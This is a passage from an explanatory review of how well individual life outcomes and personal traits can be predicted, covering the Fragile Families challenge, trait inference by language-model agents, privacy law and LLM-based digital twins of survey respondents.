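*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) tested whether these problems would disappear if researchers knew enough about each person. Its data came from a study that followed children from birth in American families, many with unmarried parents. In the project, 160 teams received up to 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years up to age nine. They then predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether it had been evicted.

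The researchers scored predictions by R², the share of the squared error that a model removes compared with predicting the average for everyone. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only 11% smaller. A simple model with four variables chosen by a domain expert did almost as well as the best entries. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

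One reply is that the sample was too small. Only half of the families were available for training, which left about six variables per family, so a model could easily have missed complicated patterns. Later work with more data gives this reply some support. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), Savcisens and colleagues trained a Transformer on detailed Danish records of health, work and income, and it predicted early death better than earlier methods did. But death is a different outcome from school grades, so this does not show that the same approach would have won the challenge.

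Another reply is that R² punishes models for randomness they can't remove. If a quarter of the variation in a questionnaire score is noise, even a perfect model can't exceed 0.75. The limit is much lower for rare events. Suppose half of all families have a 2% risk of eviction and the other half a 10% risk. A model that knows every family's exact risk would have an R² of only

0.04² / (0.06 × 0.94) = 0.03

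A model with a low score can therefore still be informative. This one identifies families who are five times as likely as others to lose their homes, although it can't predict which of those families will.

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families in depth to look for the causes of the errors. They conclude that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large datasets, because important events may go unrecorded or happen after the data end. A trait model faces the same limit, because it could represent a child's abilities exactly at age nine and still fail to predict an illness at twelve.

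### Can group forecasts succeed where individual ones fail?

A model that can't identify which families will be evicted can still predict the total number of evictions well if its individual errors are largely independent. In a group of 1,000 families with an average eviction risk of 6%, the expected number of evictions is 60, and the true number would fall between 45 and 75 about 95% of the time, which would be accurate enough to plan emergency housing.

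The experiments with people fit this pattern. Koster and colleagues' imitated players were good enough for the team to find a rule that most new players preferred, and Mi and colleagues' economic model reproduced the distribution of household spending better than it did individuals' working hours. In the wildfire study, the model captured which beliefs tend to occur together across residents with a correlation of 0.66, higher than for any single belief. That figure is imprecise, though, because it comes from only 15 pairs of beliefs.

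Adding up estimates for a large group doesn't cancel an error that all the estimates share. If rents rise sharply and every family's risk doubles, there will be about 120 evictions instead of 60, and a forecaster who added up 1,000 good estimates will miss the increase just like one who used the old average. Such changes are hard to foresee. In the first tournament reported in the Forecasting Collaborative's *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), 86 teams predicted trends such as life satisfaction and political polarisation over a year, and on average they did no better than simple statistical models.

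If conditions stay similar, a planner can therefore trust a forecast of total library visits more than a forecast for Anna. It can also set the library's opening hours without keeping records on her.

### Consent and manipulation

Trait inference makes consent difficult because people may reveal things they never chose to share. CECP's memory contains some information about a player's skill, even though the player only moved a cook around a kitchen. Refusing to share data also offers limited protection, because a model that has learned from other people how movements relate to a trait can infer that trait in someone new from only a short recording.

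The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers much of the modelling of real people, because it treats the automated evaluation of someone's preferences, behaviour or work performance as profiling. Organisations can sometimes profile people without consent if they have another legal ground, but people can often object. The regulation gives extra protection to information about matters such as health, religion and political opinions, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection also applies to information that reveals such matters indirectly. California's privacy law counts inferences used to build a profile of a consumer as personal information.

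An estimate of someone's traits can be used to help them or to exploit them. If a planner infers that Anna loves books, it can build a library near her home or charge her more to enter one. Better inference makes both easier, so the planner's objective matters as much as its accuracy. TALENTS and CECP share their partner's reward in Overcooked, but a shop or an employer often has different goals from the person it is modeling.

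Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit people's age, disability or poverty, to distort their behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A planner that used its trait estimates to offer each book lover a slightly worse deal would probably not meet the threshold of significant harm, even if the small losses added up to a large sum across the town.

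## Can language models supply the traits and social knowledge that trajectories lack?

Language models can supply useful trait categories and reasonable guesses about groups of people, but so far they add little to predictions about a particular person. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) explains that they might help because they are trained on huge amounts of text, including books, articles and social media posts, which describe a wide range of human behaviour. A recording of Anna's walks contains no such descriptions. If she hurries to the library one Friday, a language model could suggest that her book is due back, even if the recordings contain no information about loans or fines.

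### What a first guess is worth

At the fork in the planner's town, a tracker with no information about a new resident starts with a probability of 0.5 that they are a library-goer. Suppose a language model is told that the newcomer is a retired teacher and raises this to 0.8. If the newcomer turns right on the first morning, that one clear observation outweighs the language model's guess, and the probability falls to 0.31. Without the guess, it would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.10.

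If the two types behave more alike, turning left with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, it takes seven right turns in a row to cancel the same guess. A first guess helps most when each observation reveals little, as is common with real people. But a wrong guess, such as a false stereotype about teachers, also lasts longest then.

A language model can also write the list of possible traits and goals that a person would otherwise have to write for inverse planning. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called LIRAS that does this. A language model reads a description of a situation and writes a small program that specifies the rules and the agent's possible goals, beliefs and costs. A planning algorithm then applies Bayes' rule to the agent's moves. In one task, a student walks around a campus looking for lunch, and the system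 infers which food truck the student prefers and where they expected to find it.

In LIRAS, the language model supplies the categories but not their starting probabilities, which are all equal. The system's answers matched human observers' judgments about figures moving on a grid better than the answers of a version in which the language model also did the inference. This shows that LIRAS reasons somewhat as people do, but not that it can infer what a real person wants.

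### Records of who knows what

*Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) uses a language model to turn a story into a structured, step-by-step record of the state of the world and each character's perceptions, actions and mental state. Suppose Ben moves Anna's book from the table to the shelf while she is out. The record includes the book's new location and the fact that Anna did not see Ben move it, so it is easy to work out that she will look for it on the table.

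Another language model then answers questions using both the story and the record. Zhou and colleagues describe their system with the equations of a world model, but they train no models and get every prediction by prompting an existing language model.

In the first tests, the modelled agents were characters in five sets of stories and conversations. Adding the record improved accuracy in 30 of 35 combinations of model and test. The largest reported gain was 51% in relative terms. On FANToM, which uses conversations that people join and leave, OpenAI's o1 got every question right for 42% of the conversations without the record and 62% with it. The average gain across models was 11 percentage points on FANToM but only 2 on HiToM, which asks what one character thinks another believes. The HiToM gain could be due to chance.

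A plain bulleted list worked as well as computer code, so the benefit comes more from the information in the record than from its format. Records written by a less accurate model can also help. On one test, o1's accuracy rose from 83.5% to 94.3% when it used records by o3-mini, which scored lower than o1 when each worked alone. Zhou and colleagues examined 64 cases that o1 got wrong using its own records and traced about 80% of the errors to mistakes in the records.

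They also used the records for a very short imagined rollout. An agent proposes something to say or do, and a language model predicts the next social state, including how the partner might interpret the proposal. The agent then revises its choice. In role-played conversations with GPT-4o as the partner, this improved performance for most combinations of models, by up to 18%. The system has no dedicated memory, so it can use evidence of a partner's lasting habits only while earlier steps remain in the prompt.

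### Rating a partner's warmth and competence

*Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, ETI, that directly targets lasting traits. ETI involves no training. It prompts a language model to rate each of its partners from 1 to 7 on eight traits and give evidence for each rating. Four traits, such as trustworthiness, describe warmth, and four, such as reliability, describe competence. These categories come from psychological research on how people judge one another, so the language model only has to recognise them in behaviour. The ratings go into the agent's prompt before its next action.

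The first tests used two repeated games against scripted partners. Each script had a fixed probability of cooperating (warmth) and a fixed probability of succeeding at what it tried to do (competence). In the stag hunt, the agent earns 2 points for hunting a hare, whatever its partner does. It earns 5 for hunting a stag if its partner does the same and succeeds, and nothing otherwise. Hunting the stag is the better choice if the partner both cooperates and succeeds more than 40% of the time. With a partner that cooperates 85% of the time and succeeds 85% of the time, hunting the stag earns 3.6 points on average. If that partner succeeds only 15% of the time, the average falls to 0.6.

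Abdurahman and colleagues compared ETI with an agent that reasoned about the same history without rating anyone. Both agents used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. ETI cut the shortfall from the best possible payoff by 77% in the stag hunt (from 65% to 15%) and by 42% in the prisoner's dilemma (from 135% to 78%). The shortfall can exceed 100% in the prisoner's dilemma because the payoffs are penalties. The paper's abstract gives the range of cuts as 45–77%, but its introduction gives 42–77%, which matches the underlying figures.

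These are large improvements over a weak baseline. The study did not include a program that counts how often the partner cooperated and succeeded, which would soon give accurate estimates of both of the script's probabilities. The result shows that a small language model uses a long history better when it has to summarise that history as traits. It is weaker evidence that the model contributed social knowledge that the history lacked.

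Abdurahman and colleagues also tested ETI with teams of language models in more complicated tasks, where a simple count would not be enough. They varied which model wrote the ratings to find out whether the content of the ratings mattered. The table shows average task scores over 100 runs. In Werewolf, villagers try to identify the players who are secretly working against them.

| Acting model | Model that wrote the ratings | Werewolf | Bargaining | Writing a research proposal |
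|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 25.3 | 57.2 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 29.5 | 57.0 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-8B | 36.5 | 58.8 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 43.3 | 59.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 55.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 55.8 | 60.5 | 70.0 |

The Werewolf and bargaining results suggest that the content of the ratings matters. Both acting models did better with Qwen's ratings, which used more of the scale, than with GPT-4o-mini's, which were mildly positive for most partners. But the research task doesn't fit this explanation, because Qwen agents did better with GPT-4o-mini's ratings than with their own. A more direct test would give an agent ratings that describe the wrong partner, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did with ToMnet's character embeddings.

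Researchers can also check the accuracy of the ratings in Werewolf, because they know each player's role. The agents rated villagers about 0.75 points more trustworthy than werewolves, and players with high maliciousness ratings were more likely to be voted out.

In the two-player games, ratings formed over 25 rounds and then frozen worked about as well in a new game as ratings updated every round, so agents can store and reuse them without constant updates. But when a partner's traits suddenly changed halfway through a stag hunt, agents with ETI judged the partner's competence less accurately than agents without it, with F1 scores of 59 and 71 out of 100.

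Stronger models may benefit less from ETI. In a preliminary test with OpenAI's o3, the villagers won 99% of Werewolf games without ETI and 97% with it. In a coding task, ETI raised o3's task score by one point but lowered its coordination score by four.

### Training on recorded interactions

*Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (Luo, 2026) changes the language model's weights. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, talks to several computer-controlled characters to arrange something, such as a team lunch or a birthday party on a tight budget. The system records the setting, what the model could observe, the characters' estimated mental states, and the model's actions and words. It also generates alternative actions and estimates how well each would have turned out. The model then trains on pairs of better and worse choices, separately for what to do and what to say.

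The model therefore learns a policy. Luo does not describe a separate network that learns to predict the next state, or a test of whether the estimated preferences and beliefs are correct. Luo also doesn't say what controls the characters, so it is unclear whether they have lasting traits that a model could learn.

Training raised the share of goals completed from 44% to 58%, and the number of episodes passed from 17 to 29 out of 45. An improvement this large is unlikely to be due to chance, although the test scores include the same kinds of measures that the training rewarded. Google's Gemini 3 Flash passed 27 episodes, which is too close to 29 to show which model is better. Luo also reports that the trained model forgot nothing as the tasks became harder, which on the easiest tasks means that it passed five of six episodes in each of three rounds.

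Luo removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. Several of the resulting models completed no goals, compared with 44% for the model before training. Luo concludes that social learning depends on training data from traceable and reliable sources. But the models could also have scored zero because those training runs damaged their basic ability to act, in which case the result would be weak evidence about social learning.

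### A partner described by vectors

These three systems describe other agents in words or ratings. *ToM2Vec*, from October 2026, argues that a verbal description tends to commit an agent to one account of its partner. In Overcooked, for example, an agent might write that its partner is about to fetch a plate when the partner is almost as likely to fetch an onion. A vector can represent both possibilities.

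ToM2Vec trains an agent to predict the language model's internal vectors at ten points in its partner's written reasoning. The agent then produces its own ten vectors before it reasons and acts. It trains only on this prediction task, with no reward for playing well.

The study compared ToM2Vec with an agent trained to write a summary of its partner's reasoning. The table shows average scores in three Overcooked kitchens, all with Qwen3-8B.

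| What the agent has to go on | Average score |
|---|---|
| Its own view only, with no extra training | 94.7 |
| Its written summary of the partner's reasoning | 97.6 |
| Its ten vectors | 106.7 |
| The partner's actual intention and next action | 117.7 |

Knowing the partner's real intentions added 23 points. The vectors provided about half of that gain and the written summary about an eighth. The vectors also raised the average score by 17 points when the agent was paired with GPT-5.4, a much stronger partner it had not trained with. The trained agent correctly predicted its partner's next action 64% of the time, compared with 55% for the untrained agent and 17% for random guessing.

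The study also tested vectors from a different kitchen or from a partner who was trying to sabotage the work, a kind of control that ETI lacks. These almost always predicted the partner's true reasoning less well, so the vectors contain information about a partner's situation and intentions. Nobody tested whether they also capture what the partner is usually like. The ten vectors are also hard to inspect, whereas a planner could read and correct a rating of Anna as unreliable.

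### Simulating a thousand people

The studies described so far modelled fictional characters, scripts and other language models. Researchers have also tried to simulate real people with language models, and many now call these simulations digital twins. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 1,000 people using transcripts of two-hour interviews. A language model received one person's transcript and predicted that person's answers to other questions.

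People don't always give the same answer twice, so the study divided the simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency when asked again. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that this normalised accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, was 0.83 with the interviews and 0.74 with only demographic facts, such as age and sex. Other papers cite 0.85 for the interviews. Normalised accuracy was 0.80 for a personality questionnaire but only 0.66 for economic games, in which people make decisions about money.

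The interviews clearly added information that demographics lacked. A second project, Twin-2K-500, replaced interviews with the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions. Its digital twins of these participants had an accuracy of 0.72, or 0.88 when divided by the accuracy of the participants' own repeated answers, which was therefore about 0.82.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) raises several objections to these two studies. The interview data are not public, so other researchers can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. Both studies used well-known surveys and experiments, whose results may have been in the language models' training text. The Twin-2K-500 study did not compare its twins with simpler versions that received only demographic facts.

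### A larger test of digital twins

Peng and colleagues therefore invited the Twin-2K-500 participants to take part in 19 new studies, on topics from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. Each participant's twin was GPT-4.1 with a prompt that included all of that person's earlier answers. The participants and their twins answered the same questions, which produced 164 outcomes.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
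|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range. It can be high even if a model's predictions don't reflect any differences between individuals. Suppose half the residents rate the library 3 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the other half rate it 5. A model that predicts 4 for everyone is off by one point each time, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. Correlation across people measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers.

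Twins given the 500 answers were not significantly more accurate than twins given only 14 demographic facts. The 500 answers did improve the correlation, so the twins contained some information about individuals. But a correlation of 0.197 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across one person's answers to different questions. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also distinguishes this measure from the correlation across people. If everyone in town likes the park and hates traffic noise, a twin based only on these shared opinions will match the pattern of Anna's answers and Ben's equally well. The correlation within one person's answers is useful for checking that a simulated person is realistic, but a planner who wants to know whether Anna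 or Ben would use a new library needs the correlation across people.

Changing the model did not help much in this study, though better models may eventually improve these results. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the participants' data. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from the original GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off.

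Later studies found similar results with different data. Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, simulated members of a Dutch survey panel from their answers before 2023 and compared the simulated answers with the members' later ones. The background information brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the real one, but predictions for individuals remained limited, and were worst for subjective questions and for people with unusual answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) reported that models asked to reproduce individuals' personality scores mostly gave scores close to the population average, though GPT-4 did better for some traits.

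### Why the twins are too alike

Peng and colleagues suggest treating the language model as a prior and the personal information as evidence. On this view, the evidence moves the twins' answers toward the real people's answers, but not far enough. The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer differed by 25% of the scale from the real person's, by 18% from that of the same model with no personal information, and by 13% from that of a model given only the demographic facts.

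*Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found the same lack of variety in answers about distrust of the health care system. The twins rarely chose the extreme options, so a hospital that relied on them could underestimate how many patients deeply distrust it.

A narrow spread is not always a mistake. If the evidence about each person is weak, the guesses with the smallest squared error stay close to the average. With a correlation of 0.2, the best guesses would vary only a fifth as much as people's real answers. The narrow spread becomes a problem when someone uses these guesses as a simulated population. To simulate a realistic town, a world model has to draw each resident's answer at random from the full range of likely ones, just as it samples each turn at the fork instead of always choosing the likelier road. Extra randomness would restore the variety, but the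 planner still could not identify which residents hold the extreme views.

The twins were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. A planner who used them to decide where to build a library would therefore have less reliable forecasts for poorer residents, who may depend on the library most.

### Groups, and people who can be asked

The evidence for simulated people is stronger when the aim is to predict groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a language model that can run on a laptop and uses no records of individuals. In 84% of cases, it correctly predicted which of two groups would score higher, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. On unseen questions from surveys it had trained on, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have had to change to match the real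 distribution, compared with 5.1% for the statistical model and 5.6% when the national figure was used for every group. This advantage is modest, and on entirely new questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, prompted with a few examples, did better than the specialised model.

Group averages can still be unreliable for a particular question. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which they calculate is roughly as accurate as asking ten real people. A planner who can easily survey 100 residents would learn more from the survey, but one who wants to screen hundreds of possible questions might save time with twins.

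Twins can also be useful without answering every question. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a twin answers survey questions for a particular worker but passes a question to the worker if its confidence is 75% or lower. The twins answered 51% of the questions, and the researchers judged their predictions highly accurate. Because the worker is available, the system doesn't have to guess when the evidence is weak. The planner could similarly predict Anna's answers when it is confident and ask her when it isn't.

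### What people do and what they ought to do

Much of the text that language models learn from describes how people should behave, which may help the models recognise promises and norms. This text can also make simulated people too virtuous. The twins in Peng and colleagues' study expressed more trust in others and more willingness to pay taxes for health care than their human counterparts did. Their answers correlated less with people's answers on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. The twins also tended to correctly answer factual questions that real participants got wrong.

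People tend to stay with whatever option is already selected, which is called the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but none in a new one. They may have reproduced a famous result from their training text without learning when people behave that way. A planner testing an unfamiliar policy needs predictions for cases like the new experiment, which have no published result to repeat.
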